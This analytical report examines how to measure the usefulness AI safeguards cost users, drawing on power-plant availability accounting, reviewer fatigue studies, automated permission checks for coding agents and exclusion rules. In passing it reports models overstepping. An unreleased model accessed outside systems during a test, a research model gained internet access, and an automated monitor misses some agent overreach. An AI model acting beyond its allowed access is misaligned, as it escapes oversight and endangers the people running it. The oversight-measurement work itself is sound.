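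Only the company can replay diverted requests on a model it keeps from the public, and it would have to restrict access to the answers because some of the requests are dangerous. Replay also tends to underestimate the loss, because people who have given up asking about blocked subjects leave no requests to replay. In a long conversation, starting the replay halfway through gives the fallback the benefit of the main model's good early answers, but if the replay starts at the beginning, the user's later messages may no longer fit the fallback's answers.

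User preference is easier to measure. A company shows people an answer from each model, without labels, and asks which is better. But this doesn't show how much better it is. If the main model's answers were always very slightly better, everyone might prefer them, even though switching to the fallback would lose very little usefulness. People may also favour a confident or well-written answer over a correct one, especially outside their own field, which could make the loss look too small. Labels bias the result in the other direction, because users who have just seen a fallback notice may expect a worse answer and rate it lower.

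Task completion is easier to interpret, because it counts finished work. Its main weakness is that the result depends on task difficulty. If both models can do nearly all of the tasks, the relative value will be close to 1. If most are just beyond the fallback's ability, it will be close to 0. A company could get almost any figure in between by changing the mix of tasks. With pass-or-fail scoring, a nearly finished job also counts as a failure, and the fallback gets the same score for a success even if it takes three times as long.

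Time to finish includes that delay. If a job takes two hours with the main model and two and a half with the fallback, including the user's corrections, the fallback's relative value is 0.8. Leaving out jobs that never finish can overstate this value. Suppose the main model finishes ten jobs in an hour each. The fallback finishes eight in 1.1 hours each, and the user abandons the other two after three hours each. Counting only finished jobs gives a relative value of 0.91. Counting all the time spent gives 0.54, because the fallback finishes eight jobs in 14.8 hours, while the main model finishes one an hour.

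Costs in money have the same problem and depend heavily on whose costs they include. Suppose a job needs $10 of computing and one hour of an engineer's time with the main model, or $5 and 1.2 hours with the fallback. At $100 an hour, the totals are $110 and $125, so the fallback's relative value is 0.88. If the company counted only computing, the fallback would look twice as good as the main model.

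For a company with access to the logs, the best approach is probably to replay diverted tasks on both models, record whether each model completes them and how long it takes, and publish the results separately for each field. A customer can't do that, but it can time a few of its own typical jobs on each model, which at least tests work it cares about.

### Performability

The rule for equivalent lost hours gives an average, which can hide big differences between users. John Meyer, a computer engineer at the University of Michigan, developed a more general approach called performability. *Performability* (Meyer, 1992) traces it to work on flight-control computers for NASA, published in 1978 and refined in 1980. When parts failed, these computers could drop their least critical tasks first, so they might lose half their computing power but much less than half their value. But safeguards on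 AI models divert work based on how dangerous it looks, so they may divert some of the most valuable work first.

Meyer's measure gives the probability that a system achieves a given level of performance:

Perf(B) = probability that performance falls in the range B

For an AI model, B could be "at least 90% of the main model's value over a month". Meyer first planned to assign a worth to each level, but decided in 1976 to leave worth out of the measure so that people could add it afterwards. In the early 1980s, researchers added reward rates, meaning the value a system produces per hour in each state. The total reward is the sum over all states of each state's rate multiplied by the time spent in it.

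Suppose a user's work follows a repeating cycle, with an average of 45 hours on the main model, 4 hours on a fallback and 1 hour with no model:

| State | Hours per cycle | Reward per hour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Fallback | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| No model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | | 48.2 |

The user gets 48.2 ÷ 50, or 96.4%, of the full value. So far, this matches the power-plant rule, which would give 1.8 equivalent lost hours per cycle.

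The model can also help engineers decide what to fix first. Halving the time on the fallback would raise the result to 97.1%, while halving the time with no model would raise it to 97.4%, so the engineers should work on the refusals first. If the fallback's reward were only 0.5, halving the time on the fallback would be better, giving 95.8% rather than 94.9%. The priority switches at a reward of about 0.73, so even a rough estimate of the fallback's reward can be enough to decide.

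Reward models can include a one-off penalty for moving between states. If the user has to spend half an hour explaining the job again after each switch to the fallback, the total reward falls to 47.7 and the result to 95.4%. Simply counting the hours in each state would leave out this penalty.

Performability also distinguishes between cases with the same average. If every user gets 96.4% of the full value, the probability of getting at least 90% is 100%. If 96% of users get the full value and the other 4% get only a tenth of it, the average is still 96.4%, but the probability of getting at least 90% drops to 96%. An AI company should publish the probabilities for several levels, because any one level is arbitrary.

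Meyer wrote in the abstract of a 1995 paper (reproduced on *Performability*, a ResiliNetsWiki page of research summaries) that after almost 20 years computer designers had yet to appreciate the usefulness of this approach. AI companies have detailed logs of which model answered each request, so the times are likely to be easier to obtain than the rewards.

### What thresholds hide

A company could avoid estimating relative value by choosing a threshold and counting everything above it as full service. Such a threshold would have the same flaw as Google's 5% error threshold, which Hauer and colleagues criticised for treating slight and near-total failures alike.

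Under Google's threshold, a 720-hour month with a steady 5% error rate has no downtime, although the failures equal 36 hours of full outage. At 5.1%, the failures equal 36.7 hours, but all 720 hours count as downtime. Amazon's cloud business avoided this jump by averaging five-minute error rates over the month.

Similar jumps would occur if an AI company counted a fallback as full service whenever its relative value was at least 0.9. Over 100 hours on a fallback, the company would report no loss if the relative value was 0.91 and 100 lost hours if it was 0.89, although the equivalent losses are 9 and 11 hours. Estimates of relative value are easily wrong by 0.02 or 0.03, so the reported figure could depend on chance alone.

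Meyer gives the example of a telephone network that counts as working as long as it completes a certain share of calls. A fault that lowers the share but leaves it above the threshold does not count as a failure. Tests of the network's normal performance don't detect it either, because they assume that nothing is broken. The drop in quality from using a fallback model can go unmeasured in the same way, because it doesn't cause an outage and a benchmark score for the main model alone leaves it out.

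Thresholds do little harm when they exclude only tiny losses. NERC lets plants leave out a derate if it is below 2% of capacity and also lasts less than 30 minutes, so each omission is equivalent to less than 36 seconds of full outage. Plants must still record a 15-minute loss of half their capacity and an hour-long loss of 1%. An AI company could use a similar rule, but it would also need to check the total, because small losses could add up across millions of users.

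## The cost of human review, waiting and extra computing

A safeguard can use up hours without blocking a request or handing it to another model. For example, an engineer may have to read each command before a coding agent can run it, and the agent sits idle when the engineer is away. An automated monitor might add a second to each step and a few percent to the computing bill. The main model still finishes the work in these cases, so the number of blocks, the number of switches and the time spent on a fallback model are all zero.

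### Four units and a common price

| Cost | Natural unit |
|---|---|
| Human review | Minutes of a person's time |
| Waiting for approval | Minutes an agent sits idle |
| Delay from automated checks | Seconds per request or action |
| Monitoring | Computing, as a percentage of what the main model uses |

Money is the easiest unit to convert them to:

cost = review hours × reviewer's hourly cost + idle hours × value of finishing an hour sooner + price of extra computing

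Idle hours here include the delay from automated checks. In a hypothetical week, one engineer works with one coding agent. Under manual approval, the agent asks permission 200 times and the engineer spends 15 seconds on each request, for a total of 50 minutes. The agent is idle for those 50 minutes and for another 200 minutes while the engineer is away from the desk. Under an automated check, the few remaining requests take 5 minutes of the engineer's time. The agent is idle for those 5 minutes and for 30 minutes of checking, which uses $10 of computing. The engineer costs $100 an hour, and finishing an hour sooner is worth $12.

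| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 50 minutes, $83 | 5 minutes, $8 |
| Idle agent | 250 minutes, $50 | 35 minutes, $7 |
| Computing | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $133 | $25 |

Dividing by $100 turns the totals into engineer's time, which gives about 80 minutes for manual approval and 15 for the automated check.

The $12 for an idle hour is the least certain number. An idle hour at night costs nothing if the job still finishes before morning, but it may cost $100 if a colleague can't start until the job is done. At $100 an hour, manual approval comes to $500 and the automated check to $77. The 15 seconds per question is also doubtful because it leaves out the time the engineer needs to get back to other work. One extra minute per question would add $333, more than everything else in the manual column combined.

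Logs don't capture all of the loss. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 launch post for its automated check, acknowledged that under the default prompts users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users who know this may never start the task, so there is no idle time to record.

### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it reported 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do read some of what they see.

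The experiment in which paid testers missed most dangerous commands is better evidence, because their catch rate fell as the session went on. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may reflect which testers were still being tested, since those who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and an engineer working on a live database would presumably read more closely.

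If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes 15 seconds to review, reviewers spend about 4.2 hours for each dangerous command. Catching one would then take roughly 25 hours of review at a 17% catch rate, or 83 hours at 5%. The one-in-1,000 rate is made up, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it.

Many users no longer review every action. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. A company that measured only the time spent on review would count this as an improvement.

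Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a gradual shift towards automatic approval as people gain experience with the agent. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but says some people may just be setting up the product the way they like it. Either way, an average over all users mixes newcomers who answer every prompt with experienced users who answer very few, so studies should report review time by experience level.

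### When more questions catch less

If answering questions depletes a reviewer's attention, each question takes time and also makes the reviewer a little worse at the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to work out how often a coding agent should ask for approval given this effect. Only some of the paper's headline results are measurements, and none involves real reviewers, so they are easy to misread.

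Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge. The actions included installing a package, deploying to a test server and deleting files through a disguised command. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model then labelled the same list while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance.

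Their agreement came to a kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for the fact that people who label at random will sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If reviewers gave matching labels 70% of the time and would have matched 37.5% of the time by chance, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375), or 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. The cautious and compliance personas agreed well (0.71), while the pragmatic persona agreed much less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47).

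This disagreement affects how often the agent has to stop for approval. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. An approval rule based on the pragmatic persona's judgement would therefore interrupt work 38 times on this list, compared with 80 times for a rule based on the cautious persona's. How many of the extra 42 interruptions are unnecessary depends on how much risk is acceptable. Real engineers might agree with each other more or less than the personas did. The personas' majority matched Turan's labels only 74% of the time.

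Turan also measured how well an automated guard, made of fixed rules and a small language model, could sort the actions. It missed dangerous actions unless it also asked about practically every safe one. Turan set the penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked at 50 times the penalty for a needless question, and asking about nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty. A smaller ratio would have allowed fewer questions. The list was also deliberately hard, so the guard should do better on an ordinary day's coding.

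The finding about fatigue comes from a simulation. Turan's imaginary reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions by the fiftieth review. Turan then varied how many of the 125 actions the guard passed on:

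| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to pass on | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard passes on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Passing everything on to reviewers was worse than passing on about two-thirds, whatever the capacity. But Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve rather than from evidence about people, and leaves fitting the curve to real reviewers for a later study.

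Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands while they were fresh, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out catching all of them. That gives some idea of how far off the curve might be. Fatigue does seem to be real, but most of the testers' misses can't be put down to it. A weaker claim holds whatever the shape of the curve. Asking about a safe action can't catch anything, so if reviewers tire at all, it can only make them worse at catching a dangerous one later. Whether it is worth asking about borderline actions depends on how steeply attention falls, and the testers' two catch rates are not enough to establish that.

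### Seconds and computing

Automated checks avoid reviewer fatigue, but they take time and use computing power. The average delay is a poor measure of what users notice. If 99% of answers arrive immediately and a safeguard holds the other 1% for a minute, the average delay is 0.6 seconds, which no user experiences. For a chat product, it's better to publish the share of answers delayed by more than, say, ten seconds. Agents take steps in sequence, so their delays add up. A one-second delay on each of 3,000 steps makes a job 50 minutes late.

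Claude Code's automated check limits delay and computing by examining only some actions closely. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's own project without any check, so routine coding has no added delay. Other actions, such as most shell commands, go through a quick yes-or-no filter, and a slower check reasons through only those the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. Sending those to the slower check reduced the share stopped to 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of the real cases of overstepping, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

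The harm from wrongly blocking an action depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent is told why the action was refused and usually finds another way, so the loss is one retry. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a job with 500 checked actions would have two such retries on average. If each took two minutes, the job would finish four minutes late. If a single wrong block ended the job instead, and mistakes occurred at random, about 87% of such jobs would fail before finishing.

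Anthropic's misuse classifiers are the best-documented example of extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which used one classifier on what users wrote and another on what the model answered. They added 23.7% to computing, even though Anthropic had built them on a smaller model to save money and assumed an efficient set-up. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true rise could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

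The 2026 version starts with a linear probe, a calculation that takes very little computing and uses signals the main model already produces while answering. A classifier that needs more computing runs only when the probe flags something suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues report computing, refusals and resistance to attack side by side for four designs, which is good practice because a designer can usually improve any one of these by making another worse. The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% was measured in its first week on live traffic. It isn't strictly comparable with the 0.38%, which came from a sample of stored conversations, but a fall of that size is unlikely to be an artefact.

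Its computing overhead is harder to estimate because the published comparison is with Anthropic's earlier designs, not with an unguarded model. The intermediate design needed over 40 times as much computing. If that design used about as much computing as the 2025 version, the overhead is now around 0.6%.

When chips are scarce, computing overhead reduces the number of requests a system can serve. With 23.7% overhead, a fixed number of chips can handle 1 ÷ 1.237, or 81%, of the requests they could handle without the classifiers. So on a full system, the 2025 classifiers reduce capacity by 19%, in addition to refusing an extra 0.38% of requests. The capacity loss is about 50 times as large as the loss from refusals, but users would notice it only indirectly, through slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices. When there are chips to spare, the overhead costs only the electricity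 and the hardware. An overhead of 0.6% hardly matters in either case.

The measured cost also depends on whose costs are counted. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the computing its automated check uses, but the check still used as much computing as before. A report on usefulness cost should include all the computing and identify who pays for it.

### Human involvement is not a cost

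Companies also publish figures on how often people take part in AI work, but these don't measure the burden of oversight. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is the source of a widely repeated figure, that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google offered it as evidence that its AI research is only partly automated, which is a reasonable use of the figure.

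The 88% rate of human involvement in changes doesn't measure what safeguards cost, mainly because most of that involvement would happen without them. Someone has to tell a coding agent what to build, and "steering" covers that as well as checking for danger. If people would have taken part in 85% of changes with no safety rules, safeguards would account for at most 3 of the 88 percentage points.

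The figure doesn't measure the time people spend either. Out of 1,000 code changes, 880 would involve a person, which would take about 29 hours at two minutes each or 1,760 hours at two hours each. A fall in the share would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the agents had improved or that staff had stopped checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI research is automated and whether people's ability to oversee it keeps up, which would help distinguish between these two explanations.

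In a survey for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, but that they also have a substantial need to check its output. A chemist who checks a calculation because the model might be wrong would still need to check it if every safeguard were removed.

To measure how much staff time safety review adds, a company could waive the review for a random half of the code changes that are low-risk under its own rules, then compare staff hours per finished change between the two halves. The trial can't include risky changes, where review probably takes longest, so it would give a lower bound on the average time review adds across all changes.

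### Counting failures and forgetting the fallback

The opposite mistake is to leave out the cost of human work. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a paper mostly about certifying and auditing AI systems, examines what happens when a regulator counts only an AI system's failures. Some companies arrange to hand the AI's work to a fallback, such as human staff, when the AI starts to go wrong, and the paper considers when this is worth doing.

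Let the AI fail on a share p₁ of tasks after it deteriorates, and let the fallback fail on a smaller share p_f. The fallback also costs f per task, on a scale where one failure costs 1. Over T tasks:

loss if the AI carries on = p₁ × T

loss if the fallback takes over = p_f × T + f × T

The fallback gives the smaller total loss only if f is less than p₁ − p_f, meaning that the loss from using it on each task is smaller than the loss from the failures it avoids. A count of failures leaves f out, so it favours the fallback however large f is, even if each task takes a committee a week.

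deVadoss put numbers on this with a simulation of 2,000 runs, each with 2,000 tasks. Halfway through, the AI's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%. The fallback failed on 1% of tasks, and a statistical monitor handed the work over when it noticed the change, which took 55 tasks on average. The monitor cut the average number of failures per run from 219.9 to 40.6. The total loss depended on the price of the fallback:

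| Fallback's cost per task | Total loss, AI carries on | Total loss with monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219.9 | 40.6 |
| 0.15 | 219.9 | 182.2 |
| 0.20 | 219.9 | 229.4 |
| 0.30 | 219.9 | 323.9 |

The ranking flipped at a cost of 0.19, as the formula predicts (0.20 − 0.01). A regulator who saw only the failures would report the same large improvement in every row. When the AI's failure rate rose only slightly, to 8%, the monitor detected the change in fewer than half of the runs, and the ranking flipped at a cost of about 0.07.

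If an average failure takes three hours to fix, the fallback is worth using as long as it adds less than 0.19 × 3 hours, or about 34 minutes, of work per task. Evaluators can measure that added work from a log of reviewers' hours, but not from a log of incidents.

deVadoss's simulation proves little beyond the arithmetic. deVadoss used no real AI system, designed the study after drafting the proposition, and treated the fallback's cost as known, although finding that cost is most of the difficulty. The simulated human fallback also never gets tired, so its failure rate stays at 1% however much work it receives. Turan's simulation and Anthropic's experiment suggest that this is optimistic.

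The study's most important simplification is that every failure does the same harm. With an average harm of h per failure, the fallback is worth using if the extra work per task, f, is less than h × (p₁ − p_f). If the average harm is 300 hours instead of three, because a few failures delete a customer's database, the limit on extra work rises from 34 minutes per task to 57 hours. Human review would then be worth almost any realistic amount of extra work, provided that the reviewers catch the most harmful failures.

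## Exclusions from the count

Companies usually leave some losses out of the availability figures they publish. A rule for leaving out a loss is called an exclusion. Common exclusions cover planned maintenance, very short interruptions and causes outside the operator's control. AI companies can also exclude blocks that they judge correct. Each of these exclusions has a reasonable justification, but a company can also use it to leave out losses it would rather not report.

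### Planned maintenance

The count excludes scheduled maintenance because customers who know about an interruption in advance can work around it. A laboratory that hears on Monday that its AI model will be down on Sunday morning loses very little. Counting maintenance as failure would also give operators a reason to put it off.

Excluding planned repairs from the count helps the operator a lot. A promise of 99.5% availability allows 3.6 hours of failure in a 30-day month, and one four-hour repair exceeds that. If the operator can call the repair "planned" by announcing it an hour beforehand, a month with no other failures is reported as 100% available.

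PJM, which runs a large electricity grid in the eastern United States, compromises by adding a quarter of a generator's maintenance time to the generator's forced outage rate and the rest to its forecast of scheduled outages (PJM, 2020). A unit with a forced outage rate of 6% and a maintenance rate of 4% is therefore rated at 7%. An owner can still improve the rate by relabeling a breakdown as maintenance, but the hours stay in the records.

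### Short and partial losses

Very short interruptions are the easiest to justify excluding, because recording each one takes effort and users may not notice them, but they add up. If an AI company ignored interruptions of less than five minutes, a user could lose 160 minutes in a month to forty four-minute interruptions and none of that time would be counted, while a single 160-minute interruption would be counted in full. Publishing the number and total length of the ignored interruptions would fix most of this problem.

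A minimum size can cause bigger errors than a minimum length. NERC's *GADS Wind 2024 Concepts* (2023), training material for wind-plant operators, starts a reportable event when faults have stopped at least 20 MW of turbines. In one of its examples, ice halves the output of every turbine at a 100 MW plant for two hours. No turbine stops completely, so the operator has no event to report. If the plant would otherwise have run at full power, it lost 100 MWh. The operator does have to report a fault that stops 20 MW of turbines for 15 minutes, which loses at most 5 MWh.

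The reason for counting only stopped turbines is that anyone can check whether a turbine has stopped, whereas wind varies, so any figure for what a plant should have produced is an estimate that people can dispute. An AI company could make the same case for counting only requests that got no answer. But under that rule, it could send every user to the fallback model for a whole day and report no event.

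### Causes outside the operator's control

If a tornado brings down the power line outside a plant, the plant can't deliver electricity, but its managers did nothing wrong. Anyone measuring how well they run the plant has good reason to exclude that outage.

NERC's *GADS Data Reporting Instructions* (2024) calls such causes "outside management control" and lists them by code. The list includes floods, cyberattacks, pandemics and proceedings started by a regulator. The harder cases depend on what managers could have chosen differently:

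| Cause | Outside the plant's control | Within it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | The pipeline breaks | The plant's gas contract allowed the supplier to cut it off |
| Strike | Company-wide dispute | Dispute with the plant's own managers |
| Environmental limit | Hot weather, with equipment working as designed | Emissions over the limit because of poor maintenance |

Operators must report every outage, whatever its cause. Some companies had wanted to omit outages beyond the plant's control or relabel them as events with no lost output, but NERC emphatically rejects both practices. It calculates every figure twice, once with all events and once without those beyond the plant's control. The first figure serves as the benchmark. The second has an X in front of its name so that nobody can present it as the first. Calculating both takes little extra work once the data exist. GE Vernova's *Performance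 Records*, a manual for power-plant software, describes creating records of either kind.

NERC adopted this policy in 2004, and it was still in the January 2024 edition for conventional plants. It probably still applies, because Texas RE's *Important GADS Reporting Information*, a notice from a regional reliability body, describes the 2025 changes to the instructions as corrections and clarifications. NERC stopped collecting voluntary outside-control data for wind plants from January 2024, and Power Factors' *Drive*, a guide to wind and solar software, tells customers not to use those categories for later periods. Wind operators now record an outage together with the conditions at the time, such as a hurricane or a state of emergency, which helps explain the outage without excluding it from the count.

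PJM's manual allows outages from a natural disaster to be left out of a plant's history only if PJM itself thinks a repeat is unlikely, and only for outage rates used in forecasting. The manual's example is the flood from Hurricane Agnes in 1972.

Plant owners have a financial interest in such definitions, because grid operators pay them for capacity that will be available when needed. According to Utility Dive, PJM's independent market monitor estimated that a new availability metric had raised revenue in one auction by about $4.4 billion, or nearly 50%. This suggests why owners might want to misuse exclusions, but it is not evidence that they do, because PJM itself made the change and it concerned the whole metric.

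### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5's first 30 days ran from 9 June to 8 July 2026. Because of the US export controls, customers could not use it for about 19 of those days, from 12 June until it returned on 1 July. It was therefore available for about 11 days out of 30, or about 37%. If Anthropic excluded the suspension because it was a government order, availability would be close to 100%, provided there were no other outages.

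The suspension seems to have been outside Anthropic's control. NERC lists regulators' orders among such causes, and this one took effect immediately. Anthropic also reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government, and that government researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the suspension looks more like a plant outage caused by a new rule than one caused by poor maintenance.

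But the order restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By analogy with NERC's fuel rule, some of this loss may be Anthropic's responsibility, as it would be for a power plant that had bought gas on a contract the supplier could interrupt. Holding Anthropic responsible for much of the loss would be harsh, since hardly any online service checks its users' nationality and Anthropic had no notice.

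Anthropic also had some control over how long the suspension lasted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that officials ended the licensing requirement once the company had made several security promises. By then Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. A quicker agreement might have brought the model back sooner.

The figure depends heavily on the answer. The third row below assumes, for illustration, that the order covered 60% of use and that the other 40% counts against Anthropic. The last two rows give credit for Opus 4.8, which customers could still use. They convert the 19 days into equivalent lost time using Opus 4.8's scores relative to Fable 5 on Mercor's software engineering test (0.69) and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (0.98).

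| Treatment of the 19 days | Availability over 30 days |
|---|---|
| All lost | 37% |
| All excluded | 100% |
| 40% of use counted as lost | 75% |
| Opus 4.8 worth 0.69 of Fable 5 | 80% |
| Opus 4.8 worth 0.98 of Fable 5 | 99% |

The 37% also depends on the window chosen. The same 19 days are 10.6% of the 180 days from the launch to 5 December. The 37% also applies only to customers who used Anthropic's own products, because those who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer to get it back.

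Any estimate of what users lose because of safety measures has to include the 19-day suspension. The government acted because of a weakness in a safeguard, and users lost access to the model regardless of who was to blame. The figure without the suspension shows how well Anthropic ran the service when it was allowed to.

That second figure depends on how the suspension is excluded. Suppose Fable 5 had also failed for 12 hours during its 11 available days. Dropping the suspension from the period gives 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95.5%. NERC's method instead adds the excluded time to the available hours and keeps the period at 30 days, which gives 29.5 ÷ 30, or 98.3%. This counts the 19 suspended days as faultless service. NERC warns that figures adjusted this way occasionally exceed 100%.

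If a plant was already running at reduced power when an excluded outage began, NERC still counts that reduction for the hours the outage covered. Fable 5 had a reduction of this kind, because its classifiers would have kept diverting biology questions throughout June. Over 30 days without a suspension, a user who loses 5% of the model's value to safeguards whenever it is running would lose the equivalent of 1.5 days and get 95% of the full value. Counting the 5% only on the 11 available days, but still dividing by 30, gives 98%.

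Customers planning for next year need to know whether a suspension could happen again. Under PJM's test, a company could leave the 19 days out of a forecast only if a repeat were unlikely. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Because these two interventions came so close together, a forecast should allow for further ones.

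### Pauses that a company chooses

OpenAI has paused some of its work for safety reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause. From 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

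The 11 days of training lost to the September pause should count as unplanned downtime, even though the pause was voluntary. Engineers normally call an outage planned when the operator has scheduled it well ahead, whereas OpenAI was responding to an incident. If training were a service with its own availability figure, it would have been available for 19 of September's 30 days, or 63%.

The pause would not have shown up in an uptime figure for OpenAI's customers, because it applied to research and not to the models they were using. But it may have delayed their access to the next model. If the whole delay carried through to release, they would get that model 11 days late. A customer who finds the current model 90% as useful as the next one would then lose 1.1 equivalent days. The true delay could be shorter, since researchers can prepare data or write code while training is stopped.

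Comparing the two companies shows how an exclusion can create a bad incentive. If a reporting rule excluded halts ordered by a government but counted voluntary halts of a public service, a company that found a serious flaw would get a better score by waiting for the government to act than by suspending the model itself. Excluding voluntary halts too would remove that incentive, but it would let a company label any embarrassing outage a safety pause. Reporting both kinds of halt, with the cause of each, avoids both problems.

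### Blocks judged correct

An availability figure can reasonably leave out requests that nobody should fulfill, such as a request for help building a weapon. Few people would count blocking such a request as a loss of usefulness.

The trouble is that the company usually decides which blocks were correct. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which safeguards block 300. The company judges 250 of those blocks correct and removes them from the total:

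- With every block counted, availability is 9,700 ÷ 10,000, or 97%.
- With 250 removed, it is 9,700 ÷ 9,750, or 99.5%.
- If outside reviewers find that 100 of the 250 came from people doing legitimate work, it is 9,700 ÷ 9,850, or 98.5%.

A correct block can still make a model less useful. Anthropic wrote that the behaviour in Amazon's report involved only routine defensive security work, but it trained the classifier it added before Fable 5's return to block the technique, and the classifier does so almost every time. These blocks are correct by the classifier's own standard, so excluding correct blocks from the count would remove all of them, including those that stop a defender from doing ordinary work.

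NERC's approach would carry over fairly well. A company would record a cause for every block and publish the figures with and without the blocks it considers correct. Anthropic already sends developers something like a cause code. Bricken and colleagues explain that a refusal from a Fable 5 classifier can include a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The category is sometimes missing, and it identifies only the subject, not whether the block was correct. Someone outside the company would still have to judge that for a sample of blocks.

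### Refusals that look like successes

Some losses go uncounted even when no rule excludes them. For example, ordinary error monitoring misses refusals from Anthropic's API. Web services answer each request with a status code, which is 200 for success, in the 400s for a problem with the request, and in the 500s for a server failure. The API returns refusals with the code 200, so a program can recognise them only from the response's `stop_reason` field.

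This is defensible because the server did what its designers intended, and many programs automatically resend a request after a server error, which would be pointless here. A classifier can also interrupt an answer after half of it has reached the user, when the status code has already been sent.

The effect on an uptime figure can still be large. Suppose a developer sends 100,000 requests in a month. The main model answers 91,800 and the fallback answers 5,000, while 3,000 end in a refusal and 200 in a server error.

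| What counts as good service | Availability |
|---|---|
| Any response with code 200 | 99.8% |
| An answer from either model | 96.8% |
| An answer from the main model | 91.8% |

Ordinary capacity problems can also be counted as successes. When the fallback's server is overloaded, the developer sees only a refusal, which looks like a safety decision. Developers can identify these cases because the response then includes a field called `recommended_model`, which names the fallback to try directly. Bricken and colleagues say that this field is filled in only when a developer has set up a fallback and it couldn't run.

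Other refusals are partly the developer's doing. At Fable 5's launch, developers had to request the fallback in every call because no setting turned it on for a whole account. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can omit the fallback. Anthropic could fairly blame the developer for such a refusal, but the developer could reply that the classifier should not have blocked the request. NERC avoids many such disputes by drawing a physical boundary, usually at the transformer that connects a plant to the grid. An AI company and its customers would have to agree on a boundary in writing.

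In a service agreement, a provider promises a level of uptime and offers compensation if it falls short. Whether it has met that promise depends on how the agreement defines an error. If only codes in the 500s count, the provider in the example has delivered 99.8% and meets a promise of 99.5%, although more than 8% of requests got no answer from the model the developer asked for. Under that definition, the provider would owe nothing even if its safeguards refused every request for a month. A customer whose work is likely to trigger safeguards should check whether refusals and fallback answers count as errors, and whether blocked requests are left out of the total. If the agreement offers no protection, the customer could ask for a separate limit on refusals of legitimate requests, though someone would again have to decide which requests were legitimate.

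## Gaming the figures and auditing them

A provider that promises compensation can avoid paying it by improving the service or, often more easily, by improving only the figure that determines whether payment is due.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. Central banks had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, and hoped to use it to set policy. Goodhart's law holds that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

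Goodhart's wording is more exact because it concerns a relationship between two things. Suppose an AI company's intervention rate falls on ten occasions in three years, nine times because engineers improved a classifier and once because someone changed the counting rules. A fall in the rate is then good evidence that users are losing less. If the company starts paying bonuses for a low rate, improving a classifier remains as hard as before, but changing a counting rule takes only an afternoon. If the next three years bring nine falls from classifier improvements and 21 from rule changes, only 30% of the falls mean that users are better off.

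### Who gains from a wrong figure

A developer selling a model has an incentive to understate how much its safeguards reduce usefulness. It can choose a flattering unit, count fallback answers as full service, or classify most of its blocks as correct. Low intervention counts are a selling point, and Anthropic advertised about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Kelly, whose company sells its own safeguards for coding agents, presented the same figure as a drawback, under a picture of a vendor's safeguard dial turned down.

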